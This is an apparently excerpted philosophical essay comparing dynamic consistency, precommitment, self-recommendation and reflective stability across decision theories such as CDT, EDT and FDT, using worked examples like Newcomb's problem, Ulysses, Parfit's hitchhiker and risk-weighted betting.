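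In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson defends orthodox Bayesianism against the charge that it cannot handle such cases. De Canson holds that a person who becomes aware of a new possibility gains the ability to draw finer distinctions. Alice would then keep her original prior and divide it more finely, though she would still have to decide how much credence to give each part.

An open-minded agent might also prefer to become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues suggest that she would need at least one of three reasons: that open-mindedness takes more computation, that it could lead her to beliefs or preferences she does not now endorse, or that others would treat her differently. Alice might have the third reason, because a normal driver swerves for someone who will never reconsider. But to decide at the outset, she would have to estimate the cost of ignoring possibilities she has not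 yet thought of, and Macé and colleagues' model does not represent beliefs about that cost.

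## Which properties imply which

The grower who hears a forecast before planting has all of these properties. She ranks the plan "rice if wet, wheat if dry" first both before and after the forecast. She would pay nothing to bind herself to it, her theory recommends the strategy she follows, and she has no reason to rewrite the procedure that produces it. But her case is unusually favourable, and in less favourable cases an agent can have some of these properties without the others.

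### Premises that secure every property

An agent has all of these properties if she meets eight conditions:

- Neither the state of the world, nor the news she will receive, nor the decisions she will face depend on her choices or on how she is disposed to choose.
- Her utilities stay fixed.
- She conditionalizes on what she learns.
- She maximizes expected utility.
- She makes only finitely many choices.
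- Her procedure affects the outcome only through the choices it produces.
- Computation is free.
- She can establish that a successor running her procedure will choose as well as she would.

The list also takes for granted that she expects to follow her theory without lapses, which the alcoholic outside the bar does not.

Under these conditions, choosing well at each point yields the best plan, so she is dynamically consistent and gains nothing by binding herself. Her theory also recommends itself, because procedures matter only through the choices they produce, and no other procedure can produce better choices than hers. Since she trusts her successors, she can then approve a copy of herself.

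The conditions do not make the grower reflectively stable. A lookup table that lists "rice if wet, wheat if dry" is worth 8.8 to her, as much as a program that calculates expected utilities. If she approves anything that ties for best, she may replace the program with the table.

An agent can also have one of these properties without meeting every condition. For example, an agent who discounts at a constant rate is dynamically consistent even though her utilities change, and maximin recommends itself even though it doesn't use expected utility.

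### Dropping the premises about the agent

An agent whose utilities change, as Ulysses' do, loses dynamic consistency in the preference sense and wants to bind his later self. Whether he would also change his decision procedure depends on whether his values count as part of it. Ulysses would gladly protect his values from the song, but he may not want to change the rule he uses to choose acts based on those values.

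Failing to conditionalize has similar effects. Suppose the grower expects to ignore any wet forecast and plant wheat. She will get 7.2 instead of 8.8, so she would pay up to 1.6 to bind herself to follow the forecast. Her decision theory undermines itself if it includes the way she actually updates, but if it tells her to conditionalize, the fault is that she doesn't follow it.

Whether rationality requires conditionalization is also debatable. Briggs explains in *Distorted Reflection* that the same kind of argument, in which bets made at different times guarantee a loss, can defend both conditionalization and van Fraassen's Reflection principle. Apparent counterexamples to Reflection therefore cast doubt on this defence of conditionalization.

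An agent who does not maximize expected utility may have some choice about which of these properties to give up. If she violates independence, she can keep dynamic consistency by letting past risks affect her present preferences, as Machina proposed. But if her decision theory is structural, it will still undermine itself for some credences about the decisions she will face.

Because Eve faces infinitely many choices that jointly determine one outcome, she wants to bind herself, and her theory does not recommend itself. An agent who might face any of infinitely many decision problems, but will face only one, can still have a theory that recommends itself.

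### Outcomes that depend on the choice

Newcomb's problem and the baseball bets both involve a predictor, but a choice can be evidence about the state of the world without one. In Yudkowsky's Newcomb's Soda, an experimenter gives each subject one of two sodas at random and then offers chocolate or vanilla ice cream. One soda causes an unconscious desire for chocolate and the other for vanilla. Everyone who drank the soda that causes the desire for chocolate gets $1,000,000, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream gets $1,000. In earlier trials, 90% of those who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda.

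Suppose a follower of EDT takes these figures to apply to her. Once she has drunk the soda, the expected value of choosing chocolate is $900,000 and that of vanilla is $101,000. Before she drinks it, binding herself to a flavour is no evidence about which soda she will get, so vanilla is worth $501,000 and chocolate $500,000. She would therefore pay up to $1,000 to bind herself to vanilla. Nobody has predicted her choice, and she learns nothing between the two times except that she has drunk one of the sodas. CDT recommends vanilla both before and after she drinks.

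A demand for binding can also arise without any change of mind. Yudkowsky takes a game from McClennen in which Row moves first. Row can trust Column or play safe, and Column can then share or grab. In each cell, Row's payoff comes first:

| | Column shares | Column grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Row trusts | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row plays safe | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever Row does, Column does better by grabbing. Row foresees this and plays safe, so each gets 2. If Column could visibly bind herself to share whenever Row trusted her, she would get 3, so she would pay up to 1 for a way to do this. A private resolution would not help, because Row would not know about it.

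Suppose Row can see the device but cannot otherwise tell how Column will choose. Column's preference for grabbing never changes, and she would do no better by adopting a strategy of sharing without announcing it. She is dynamically consistent, her theory is self-recommending, and she has no reason to rewrite her procedure. Yet she wants to bind herself because binding, unlike a change in her choices alone, changes what Row does.

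In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz reports that some forms of CDT violate the principle that an agent who may rationally choose a plan may also rationally carry it out. He reports violations even for ideally rational agents whose basic desires are stable and who learn nothing relevant between their choices.

### A proposed chain of implications

In an early discussion on LessWrong, a commenter replying to Yudkowsky suggested that any agent that violates Desire Reflection also violates dynamic consistency, and that any agent that violates dynamic consistency also violates reflective consistency. The commenter did not claim the converse of either implication. Yudkowsky also makes the second claim, arguing that dynamically inconsistent agents wish their future algorithm would decide differently. Both implications hold only under further conditions.

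The lottery case in *Desire Reflection* is a counterexample to the first implication. Mary knows she will later hope that she did not buy a ticket, but this does not make her dynamically inconsistent, because by then she has no choice left to reverse.

The change in desire must also reverse a ranking. Suppose a traveller values going by train at 8, by bus at 3 and on foot at 0, and expects to value them tomorrow at 8, 6 and 0. She violates Desire Reflection, but she takes the train either way. (The example needs three options because Arntzenius allows desirabilities at different times to be rescaled. With only two options, rescaling could remove any change that left their order the same.)

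Suppose an agent now prefers X to Y but expects that, on average, she will later value Y more than X. Then something she might learn would make her prefer Y. She is dynamically inconsistent if her best plan is to do X whatever she learns, following that plan could lead her to learn this, and she could still switch to Y. The baseball bettor who follows EDT meets all these conditions. The converse fails, since Johnny, with his button, turns against his plan without violating Desire Reflection.

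Yudkowsky defends the second implication for what he calls time-invariant problems, in which the outcome depends on what the agent does but not on when she decides to do it. Suppose that at 7:00 she wants to do A at 9:00, but at 8:00, having learned nothing new, she wants to do B instead. At 6:00 she can compare the two outcomes. If the outcome of A is better, she will wish for an algorithm that still favours A at 8:00, and if the outcome of B is better, for one that already favours B at 7:00. Yudkowsky suggests applying the term "dynamically inconsistent" only to agents who are reflectively inconsistent in this way, which makes the implication partly a matter of definition.

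If dynamic inconsistency means only that the agent's ranking of plans reverses, the argument needs further premises. She must foresee the reversal and expect to face the problem. She must also be able to rewrite her decision procedure at a smaller loss than the reversal would cause, and have no other remedy with a smaller loss still. A person can often commit to a single act in advance without changing her procedure.

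Take the present-biased saver who will choose between 6 on day 1 and 10 on day 2. On day 0 these are worth 3 and 5 to her, and she expects to take the 6. Suppose she can lock away the early reward at a cost of 0.5, or train herself to carry out all her earlier plans at a cost of 1. Her options on day 0 are worth:

| | One such choice ahead | Ten such choices ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 3 | 30 |
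| Lock away each early reward | 4.5 | 45 |
| Train herself to keep her plans | 4 | 49 |

If she has one choice ahead, she buys the lock and keeps her decision procedure, but if she has ten, she would rather train herself to use a different procedure. She is dynamically inconsistent in both cases, but reflectively inconsistent only when she expects enough reversals to make the training worthwhile.

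### When binding and self-recommendation coincide

An agent wants to bind herself exactly when her theory fails to recommend itself, provided that she expects to follow the theory, she could bind herself to any strategy, and binding would affect the outcome only through the choices it fixes. Column's case doesn't meet the last condition, because Row reacts to the binding device itself.

Suppose also that the agent's decision procedure matters only through the choices it produces, that she can rewrite it without loss, and that she can recognize the best procedures and approves only those. Then she is reflectively consistent if and only if her theory recommends itself.

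An agent can be reflectively consistent and still have dynamically inconsistent preferences. A resolute Ulysses would stick to his plan and sail home unbound, so before the voyage he has no reason to bind himself or change his decision procedure. Yet his ranking of the plans reverses when he hears the Sirens' song.

### Code that pays and code that stays

Suppose the grower learns that a scanner will read her program and pay 1 unit if it finds the lookup table. The table would lead to the same planting as her present program, so she doesn't want to change any of her choices. But the table is worth 9.8 and her present program is worth 8.8, so she replaces the program. She remains dynamically consistent, does not want to bind her later choices, and follows a theory that still recommends itself, yet she is reflectively inconsistent about calculating expected utilities.

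Yudkowsky gives a more dramatic version called the Alphabetical Box. Box A holds $1,000 and box B holds $2,000. A superintelligence that can read the agent's thoughts will kill her daughter unless she picks box A because it comes first alphabetically. Picking it to save the child does not count. If the agent can edit her own code, she will add an exception that makes her choose alphabetically in this case. Yudkowsky concludes that an expected utility maximizer can be reflectively inconsistent without being irrational, and he would think worse of an algorithm that refused to rewrite itself under such a threat.

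An agent's desires can also be about her decision procedure. *A desire that thwarts decision theory* describes someone whose only basic desire is not to maximize expected utility. If she is certain that this is her only basic desire, then arguably all her options always have the same expected utility, so she maximizes it whatever she does. She would therefore not prefer to rewrite herself to use another procedure, even though her present one guarantees that she never gets what she wants.

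An agent can also keep a procedure that she ranks below another. Suppose the grower's program runs so slowly that she loses 1 unit, leaving her with 7.8. A faster program would give her 8.8, but the lease on her computer imposes a fine of 5 for changing the software. Switching would leave her with 3.8, so she keeps the slow program. She would also keep the slow program if the software were impossible to change, though she would still prefer the fast one.

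Whether an agent is reflectively consistent depends on which decision procedure she would approve if she were free to change hers. She may keep a procedure only because she cannot change it, so its persistence is weak evidence that she approves of it.

### Losing in one sequence, winning overall

An agent can also lose out in a particular sequence of choices and still prefer her own pattern of choices to every alternative open to her. In an example from Pettigrew's 2025 lecture handout, an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that Paolini will win her tennis match. The agent will have two chances to pay £1 for a bet that pays £3 if it wins, so she gains £2 or loses £1 on each bet she takes. In sequence A, the first bet is on Paolini to win and the second is on Paolini to lose. In sequence B, both bets are on Paolini to win. The agent gives each sequence a probability of ½.

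She is very risk-averse, with the risk function r(p) = p³. On its own, each bet is worth −1 + (½)³ × 3 = −£0.625 to her, so she declines them all. In sequence A she gains nothing, although accepting both bets would have guaranteed her £1.

Pettigrew states that she nevertheless prefers always declining to any other combination she could implement. The handout leaves out the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. The first bet is the same in both sequences, so she cannot accept it in one and decline it in the other. By the time of the second bet, she can tell the sequences apart. That leaves eight strategies, whose total payoffs in pounds are:

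| Bets accepted | A, Paolini wins | A, Paolini loses | B, Paolini wins | B, Paolini loses | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First, and second in A | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −0.14 |
| Second in A only | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.55 |
| Second in B only | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 | −0.55 |
| First only | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | −0.63 |
| Second in either | −1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −0.63 |
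| All | 1 | 1 | 4 | −2 | −0.69 |
| First, and second in B | 2 | −1 | 4 | −2 | −1.17 |

Each column has a probability of ¼. The runner-up, for instance, has a worst payoff of −£1, a ¾ chance of at least £1 and a ¼ chance of £2. Its value is −1 + (¾)³ × 2 + (¼)³ × 1, or about −£0.14.

The word "implementable" is essential. Accepting both bets in sequence A and neither in B would pay £1 or nothing, which is worth (½)³ × £1 = £0.125 to her. She would prefer this to declining everything, but to do so she would have to know the sequence before the first bet.

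Her preference also depends on how likely she thinks each sequence is. If she gave sequence A a probability above about 58%, she would prefer accepting the first bet, and also the second if the sequence is A, to declining every bet. If she still judged each bet by itself, she would decline them all, and her theory would no longer recommend the strategy she followed. If she were certain of sequence A, she would pay up to £1 to bind herself to accept both bets.

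### Problems that reward only choices

Because of cases like the Alphabetical Box, Yudkowsky counts reflective inconsistency against a theory only in problems he calls decision-determined. Of the agent's features, only what she chooses, or what sort of choice she would make, can affect the outcome in these problems. An agent who reaches a choice alphabetically must fare as well as one who reaches the same choice by calculation.

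The restriction excludes cases where a scanner rewards agents for having particular code, where payoffs depend on how long a program takes to run, or where a gene affects both a person's health and her choices. Someone with a harmful gene may do worse than others whatever she chooses, and may wish she had different genes without wishing she had a different algorithm. Newcomb's problem satisfies the restriction if the predictor responds only to which choice the agent will make. Nozick's original version does not, because his predictor also leaves the opaque box empty for anyone he expects to decide by tossing a coin.

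Yudkowsky calls a narrower class of problems action-determined. In these, the outcome depends only on acts the agent has actually performed, which excludes Newcomb's problem. He claims that, for this class, no algorithm can outperform CDT and CDT is reflectively consistent. But Eve's outcome depends only on which pieces she takes, and a follower of CDT in her position does far worse than someone who stops after a hundred pieces. The claim therefore requires finitely many choices. It also requires fixed utilities, since Ulysses' outcome likewise depends only on what he does.

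For the wider class, Yudkowsky imagines an agent called Gloria. She works out how much people who make each choice can expect to receive, then makes the choice with the highest expected payoff. In Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor, one-boxers can expect $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000, so she takes one box. She never wishes for a different algorithm, because payoffs in these problems depend only on choices and she always makes the most profitable one. This conclusion is nearly true by definition. The harder task is to find a general algorithm that behaves like Gloria without first being told what each kind of chooser receives.

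Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) is meant to be that algorithm. In the comments on his *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai offered a counterexample. Three programs enter a tournament, and two of them are paired in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player 5, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 6 while the other player gets 0. Two of the three programs run TDT. The agent submits the third, and the others can read its code.

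If she submits a program that runs CDT, it will defect. Each TDT program assigns equal probability to meeting the other TDT program, which will make the same choice, and meeting the CDT program. Cooperating therefore has an expected payoff of ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5, while defecting has an expected payoff of 1, so the TDT programs cooperate. The CDT program gets 6 if it plays. A third TDT program would get only 5, so even a follower of TDT should submit a CDT program.

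In the comments on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky replied that, if he wanted to defend his claim, he would place this problem outside the class. The other programs respond to how the submitted program reaches its decision, so different algorithms face different payoffs for the same choice. He also suggested that the TDT programs might defect against a submitted CDT program to discourage anyone from submitting one. Neither of them settled which programs would prevail. The first answer protects the theorem, but it excludes programs that read one another's code, which are an obvious setting for a theory of self-modifying agents.

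Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, questions whether the usual problems are any fairer than the excluded ones. In his example, Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only for people who would take two boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone should take both boxes here, but people who would one-box in the original get $1,000, while those who would two-box get $1,001,000.

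Yudkowsky's definition excludes the Revenge for anyone who never meets the original problem, because it allows outcomes to depend only on decisions that the agent definitely faces. But it also seems to exclude Parfit's hitchhiker, an example Yudkowsky relies on. A driver will rescue a hitchhiker stranded in a desert only if she expects him to reward her afterwards. If he would not reward her, she leaves him there, and he never faces the decision about the reward.

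Suppose the definition is relaxed to cover decisions the agent might face, and a fair coin determines whether she gets Newcomb's problem or the Revenge. If the predictions are perfect, the values of being disposed to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem are:

- one box: ½ × $1,000,000 + ½ × $1,000 = $500,500
- two boxes: ½ × $1,000 + ½ × $1,001,000 = $501,000

Gloria would now two-box in Newcomb's problem, and would one-box only if the problem had a probability above about 50.03%. A reader replied to Schwarz that people often reward those they expect to be trustworthy, whereas demons like his are rare. That may well be true, but it concerns which problems are common, and the restriction to choices does not by itself favour one-boxing.

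### Does sophisticated choice recommend itself?

If a sophisticated chooser's preferences never conflict over time, she acts as a naive or resolute chooser would, so she has no reason to change how she chooses. When her preferences do conflict, she may prefer to be resolute, as Ulysses would before the voyage. Yudkowsky reports McClennen's view that sophistication is a retreat to second best.

Even if such resolve is impossible, and so isn't a real alternative, a sophisticated chooser can still rank naive choice above sophisticated choice. Suppose an agent can take only one reward, worth 4 on day 1, 7 on day 2 or 10 on day 3. As before, she gives full weight to a reward today and half weight to any later reward.

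If she is naive, she compares 4 with half of 10 on day 1 and decides to wait. On day 2 she compares 7 with 5 and takes the 7. If she is sophisticated, she foresees on day 1 that she would take the 7 on day 2. That 7 is worth only 3.5 to her on day 1, so she takes the 4. If she is resolute, she waits for the 10.

| Way of choosing | Reward taken | Value on day 0 | Value on day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
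| Resolute | 10 on day 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Naive | 7 on day 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Sophisticated | 4 on day 1 | 2 | 4 |

On day 0, then, she would rather have a naive chooser act for her than a sophisticated one. By day 1 she prefers the sophisticated chooser to the naive one, though she still ranks a resolute chooser above both. Sophisticated choice makes her carry out the plan she adopts, but it does not ensure that she would choose to be sophisticated.

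### Cases and standpoints

For each case, the table gives the answers to four questions, judged from the standpoint named. The question about plans compares the agent's ranking from that standpoint with her ranking at the later points her best plan leads to. Unless the case says otherwise, changing procedure does not itself lower the agent's utility, and no one expects further problems of the same kind.

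| Case | Standpoint | Does her best plan stay best? | Does she want to bind herself? | Does her theory recommend itself? | Would she keep her procedure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grower | before the forecast | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Grower, prize for a lookup table | before the scan | yes | no | yes | no |
| Grower, slow program, fine for changing it | before the forecast | yes | no | yes | only because of the fine |
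| Agent who needs a proof of safety | before building a successor | yes | no | yes | cannot approve a copy |
| Column, visible device | before Row moves | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Resolute Ulysses | before the voyage | no | no | yes | yes |
| Saver, one choice, costly training | day 0 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Saver, ten choices, costly training | day 0 | no | yes | no | no |
| Eve | before the first piece | no plan is best | yes | no | no |
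| CDT in Newcomb's problem | before the prediction | no | yes | no | no |
| CDT in Newcomb's problem | after the prediction | yes | no | yes | yes |
| EDT in Newcomb's Soda | before the soda | no | yes | no | no |
| Risk-averse bettor | unsure of the sequence | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Risk-averse bettor, judging each bet by itself | certain of sequence A | no | yes | no | no |

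## Arguments that confuse the properties

Before the prediction in Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist is dynamically inconsistent, wants to bind herself, and would replace a theory that does not recommend itself. It is tempting to argue that such a theory refutes itself:

1. Before the prediction, a follower of CDT would pay to become a one-boxer.
2. So CDT recommends giving up CDT.
3. So CDT rejects itself.
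4. A theory that rejects itself is false.
5. So CDT is false.

An agent who pays to become a one-boxer could be paying to bind herself in a single choice or to adopt a new decision procedure. She can bind herself because CDT recommends it and still follow CDT everywhere else, so the second step does not follow. Schwarz adds that once the boxes arrive, an agent who has bound herself is only carrying out her earlier plan, not deciding anything. In his view, a rational agent might end up taking one box, but she could not rationally decide to.

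If she rewrites her procedure instead, CDT does recommend giving up CDT. But this is a verdict about which procedure to have before the prediction, and the third step treats it as a verdict on the acts that CDT recommends. CDT assesses the two separately. If the predictor is 99% accurate, the verdicts are:

| What she assesses | When | CDT's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Binding herself to take one box | before the prediction | worth up to $979,000 |
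| Having a procedure that takes one box | before the prediction | worth up to $979,000 more than having her own |
| Taking one box | after the prediction | $1,000 worse than taking both |

These verdicts are consistent because they concern different options at different times. Similarly, someone can recommend buying flood insurance before a flood and see no point in buying it afterwards.

Soares and Fallenstein use "unstable under reflection" and "not self-recommending" as names for the same property of CDT. Both failures occur in their example, where an agent will play the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of herself. But the grower who would win a prize for using a lookup table would replace her procedure even though her theory recommends itself, so one failure can occur without the other.

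Soares and Fallenstein's own conclusion is weaker than the fifth step. They say that CDT's faults would not matter to a self-modifying agent if the theory it chose as a replacement were satisfactory. They find the replacement unsatisfactory because, once the copies exist, CDT gives neither a reason to rewrite itself to cooperate. This objection relies on a judgment about an act, namely that defecting against a copy is a mistake, and a defender of CDT will dispute that judgment whatever she thinks about self-modification.

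The fourth step resembles Pettigrew's principle that no correct theory forbids its own use. In Pettigrew's set-up, a theory matters only through the options it picks, so one that always picks the right option can't do harm. In Newcomb's problem, such a theory can still do harm, because the predictor leaves one box empty if the agent is disposed to take both.

The principle can fail when a disposition affects the payoff directly. Let T be the correct theory of rational choice, and suppose a scanner will impose a $100 fine on anyone who follows T, whatever she chooses. Before the scan, a follower of T can switch for free to a rule that differs from T only in a problem she will never face. On any sensible theory she should switch, so T itself implies that she should stop following T. If that made T false, the same argument would refute every sensible theory.

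### Rewards for irrationality

A two-boxer can say that Newcomb's predictor is like the scanner. Gibbard and Harper consider the taunt "If you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" and reply that a predictor who rewards irrationality will make irrational people rich. David Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, prefers to call irrationality "pre-rewarded", since the money is in place before anyone acts irrationally. When the two-boxers chose, there was no million for them to take. Lewis then asks whether one-boxers can consistently deny this explanation.

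Yudkowsky quotes James Joyce's version of Newcomb's problem, in which Rachel takes the $1,000, while Irene turns it down and is rich. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were the type to refuse the money. Joyce thinks Rachel should admit that she does. But she is wishing for Irene's options, which include a million dollars, and she can still think that Irene chose badly.

Parfit argued that it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally. The father who takes a drug to defeat a robber does this. Parfit's stranded motorist, the hitchhiker, might do it too. His driver leaves him in the desert because she expects no reward. He cannot lie convincingly and never does anything that will be worse for him, so he has reason to make himself trustworthy if he can. On Parfit's view, it does not follow that paying her is rational once he is safely home. Gauthier and McClennen accept that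 kind of inference, as they do in Kavka's toxin puzzle.

Yudkowsky agrees that doing worse than others, and knowing it in advance, does not prove that an agent is irrational. He imagines a gene that makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also makes them chew gum, which gives some protection. The death rates are:

| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% | 99% |
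| Lacks the gene | 8% | 11% |

Chewers die more often than other people because most of them have the gene, but chewing makes each person safer. A causal decision theorist would pay to bind herself to taking one box in Newcomb's problem if she could do so before the prediction, but she would not pay to bind herself to avoid gum. Yudkowsky concludes that the two problems have different structures even from her point of view.

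Yudkowsky answers Gibbard and Harper that Newcomb's predictor does not penalize people for being rational. The problem is decision-determined in his sense, so anyone who would take one box gets the million, however she arrives at that choice. Rachel therefore only wishes to be someone who takes one box, and need not wish for a particular algorithm or for Irene's genes. Yudkowsky and Soares add that saying agents have no say in which procedure they run is different from saying they have no say in what they do.

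A critic could object to any reward for dispositions, however impartial. On this view, the purpose of a decision is to bring about the effects of an act, so rewarding people for how they would decide is like paying them to believe that the sky is green. Yudkowsky answers with a version of the stranded motorist case in which a selfish driver would spend $20 on food and fuel to rescue the man and would receive $100 if he kept his word. She doesn't care whether he is rational, but she expects to profit if the chance that he will pay is above 20%, so she has an ordinary reason to predict what he will do.

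Yudkowsky also argues that CDT calculates expected utility wrongly even if a predictor does only 0.0001 better than chance. An error that small need not change the choice. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor with 50.01% accuracy is only 0.02 percentage points more likely to fill the box for a one-boxer than for a two-boxer. That difference is worth $200, less than the extra $1,000 from taking both boxes, so even an agent who counts it should take both. But the error could change how much an agent spends on each of several projects, since she can adjust those amounts by any small sum.

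This is a good answer to the charge that the predictor is prejudiced, but it doesn't repair the argument against CDT. Rachel can agree that the predictor would have rewarded her for one-boxing for any reason, and still say that turning down $1,000 gains her nothing when the million is not there. Yudkowsky thinks she should evaluate her act by taking into account how the prediction depends on what sort of choice she makes, while Joyce thinks she should hold the prediction fixed. Rachel's wish to be a one-boxer doesn't settle this disagreement, because both accept that she has it.

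### Never needing to bind oneself

Defenders of updateless theories can be tempted by an argument in the opposite direction:

1. An updateless agent already does whatever she would have bound herself to do.
2. So she never wants to bind herself or replace her procedure.
3. If a theory's followers never want to do either, the theory is correct.
4. So updateless theories are correct.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue somewhat differently. Their main case for functional decision theory (FDT) is that its followers do better. But they also count it as an advantage that FDT agents need no costly precommitments, and they say that, as far as they know, FDT is reflectively stable in fair problems.

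In one example, a blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless the agent sends $1,000 within 24 hours. The blackmailer cannot stop the program herself, and the secret would damage her too, so she runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Agents who follow CDT or EDT pay once the demand arrives, although beforehand they would have paid to bind themselves to refuse. An agent who follows FDT refuses. If the blackmailer has a 0.09% chance of wrongly expecting a refuser to pay, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, while a policy of paying costs $1,000. With these figures, the FDT agent refuses as long as the chance of error is below 0.1%.

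Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether she would want to switch temporarily to CDT when she has the letter in her hand. They say she would not, because she associates paying with being blackmailed more often. But she evaluates the switch by FDT. By CDT's standard, the switch would gain her $999,000 at that same moment. The second step of the argument is therefore true only by the updateless theory's own standard. She may have a strong reason to want another procedure, given her credences after reading the letter.

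The third step has a different problem, which is that agents with incompatible theories can each approve of their own. Arbital suggests that this may be true of both CDT's successor and an updateless theory. Yet if a predictor scanned the agent before she rewrote herself, an agent following CDT's successor takes both boxes, whereas an updateless agent would typically take one, and they cannot both be right. Yudkowsky gives a sillier example in a footnote, of an agent who always picks the first option in alphabetical order. When this agent chooses from a list of decision theories, he picks "alphabetical", because he knows of no theory that comes before it.

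A defender might say instead that one-boxers do better overall. Schwarz attributes to Wolfgang Spohn the proposal that everyone should become a one-boxer in advance, even people who have no reason to expect Newcomb's problem. This assumes that the disposition to one-box makes a difference only in problems like Newcomb's. To answer the argument, Schwarz invented Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon rewards people who would take two boxes in the original problem. There the disposition to one-box costs $1,000,000, and Schwarz sees no way to tell, without more information about the world, which problem a person is more likely to face.

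A reader answered that everyday life rewards trustworthy people and contains few such demons, but a further comment cast doubt on how much this helps FDT. Real people care about integrity, reputation and each other as well as money. If a motorist values keeping his word, CDT can recommend that he reward his rescuer. The theories may therefore agree in many everyday cases that look like Newcomb's problem.

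Yudkowsky and Soares had already mentioned a case close to the Revenge, in which a mind reader gives $1,000,000 only to people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem. They accept that no theory does best in every problem, and claim only that FDT appears to do best in fair problems, where the outcome depends on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. Schwarz denies that the Revenge is any less fair than the original.

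Fairness is also hard to define. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of an FDT agent. The game responds only to behaviour, yet the FDT agent always loses, while a CDT or EDT agent might win. They think the fair comparison would be with a game in which the CDT agent has to act differently from her own copy, but they know of no general way to translate one game into the other.

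*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (2021) describes how to build a troublesome problem for any decision theory, here called XDT. The agent can take a transparent box holding $1,000 or an opaque box that holds a prize only if XDT recommends the transparent one. A follower of XDT gets $1,000 if it recommends the transparent box and nothing if it recommends the opaque one, so XDT might be right to recommend the transparent box. But if it does, a follower of another theory would be right to take the opaque box. Unless the two agents face different problems, the rational choice then depends on which theory the agent follows. The paper describes this as peculiar.

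None of this makes updateless theories unstable. Like Gloria, an updateless agent should two-box in Newcomb's problem if she might just as easily have faced the Revenge, and one-box if the Revenge is very unlikely. She doesn't want to bind herself in either case, so her lack of need for binding can't determine how many boxes she should take.

### Abandoning a plan

Many people think that an agent who fails to carry out her own plans is irrational. Their reasoning might go as follows:

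1. At the outset, an agent ranks one plan above all others.
2. Later she does something else, although nothing has surprised her.
3. So she follows a course that is worse, by her own standards, than another she could have followed.
4. Anyone who knowingly does that is irrational.
5. So she is irrational.

The phrase "her own standards" changes meaning between the third and fourth steps. The third step uses the standards the agent had earlier, but the fourth is plausible only for the standards she has when she acts. For example, if Ulysses sails free and stays on the island, his course is worse by the standards he had before the voyage but better by the ones he has when he decides to stay.

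The argument also fails to distinguish keeping to a plan from having stable preferences, which are two kinds of dynamic consistency. Hammond's naive and sophisticated potential addicts are both liable to the same reversal of preference, but only the naive one abandons his plan. If the reversal is irrational, the sophisticated addict is at fault even though he keeps to his plan. If the fault is instead failing to foresee the reversal, the reversal itself may not be irrational.

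The philosopher Brian Hedden rejects the fourth step more generally. He holds that rationality concerns an agent's state at a particular time. What she should do now depends on her present attitudes, and an earlier plan matters only through them, for example because she remembers having good reasons for it or cares about keeping her word. In his view, she relates to her earlier and later selves much as she relates to other people. Pettigrew describes a similar idea, that a group of selves can be certain to lose money without any of them being irrational. He reports that David Christensen used it in 1991 to resist the standard argument for conditionalization, which is based on bets made at different times.

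Hedden's view still allows criticism of someone who does worse than she could have over a series of choices. Pettigrew's example is an agent who follows maximin. She first chooses between 1 unit for certain and a gamble that pays 3 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. She then chooses between another certain unit and a gamble that pays 3 if it does not rain. Under maximin she takes the certain unit each time and ends up with 2, although the two gambles together guarantee 3.

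She loses out because she considers each choice by itself. If she had taken the first gamble and counted it as part of what she owned, the second gamble would guarantee her a total of 3, while the certain unit would leave her with only 1 if it stayed dry. Following maximin, she would then pick the second gamble, and if she foresaw this, she would pick the first one too. Her mistake is to ignore what she knows at the time about her own situation, and Hedden can criticize her for that without mentioning any plan.

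It is harder for Hedden to criticize someone who makes no mistake at any particular time. Suppose a woman finds two jobs incomparable, and would still find them incomparable if the salary of either changed by $1,000. She leaves the first job for the second, then later returns to the first, which now pays $1,000 less. Each move is permissible given her attitudes at the time, but she ends up with a worse job than the one she started with. A critic can say that something has gone wrong and that only a requirement covering both moves explains it. Hedden's defender can reply that she was unlucky or unwise to start moving, but that the original salary was no longer on offer when she made the second move. This reply is consistent, but it excuses a pattern of choices that most people would criticize.

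Another reply is that agency itself requires sticking to one's plans to some degree. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Elias Schmied suggests that a person can make plans only if she can expect her later self to cooperate, an idea he says was inspired by Richard Ngo. This is a good reason to want to be reliable, but Hedden can accept that reliability is useful and still deny that each lapse is irrational.

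Pettigrew notes that his test of self-recommendation avoids the dispute about selves, because a theory can fail it in a single decision problem. A theory fails if what it recommends in that problem conflicts with how it ranks strategies for facing the problem.

### Dynamic stability, self-endorsement and self-recommendation

Loose terms make it easy to mistake one property for another. In a discussion on LessWrong, Martín Soto called some decision theories "dynamically unstable", and Wei Dai asked what this meant. Dai understood dynamic inconsistency as making a plan, starting on it and failing to follow it. A sophisticated chooser never does that, so Soto seemed to have something else in mind, perhaps whether an agent wants to commit herself.

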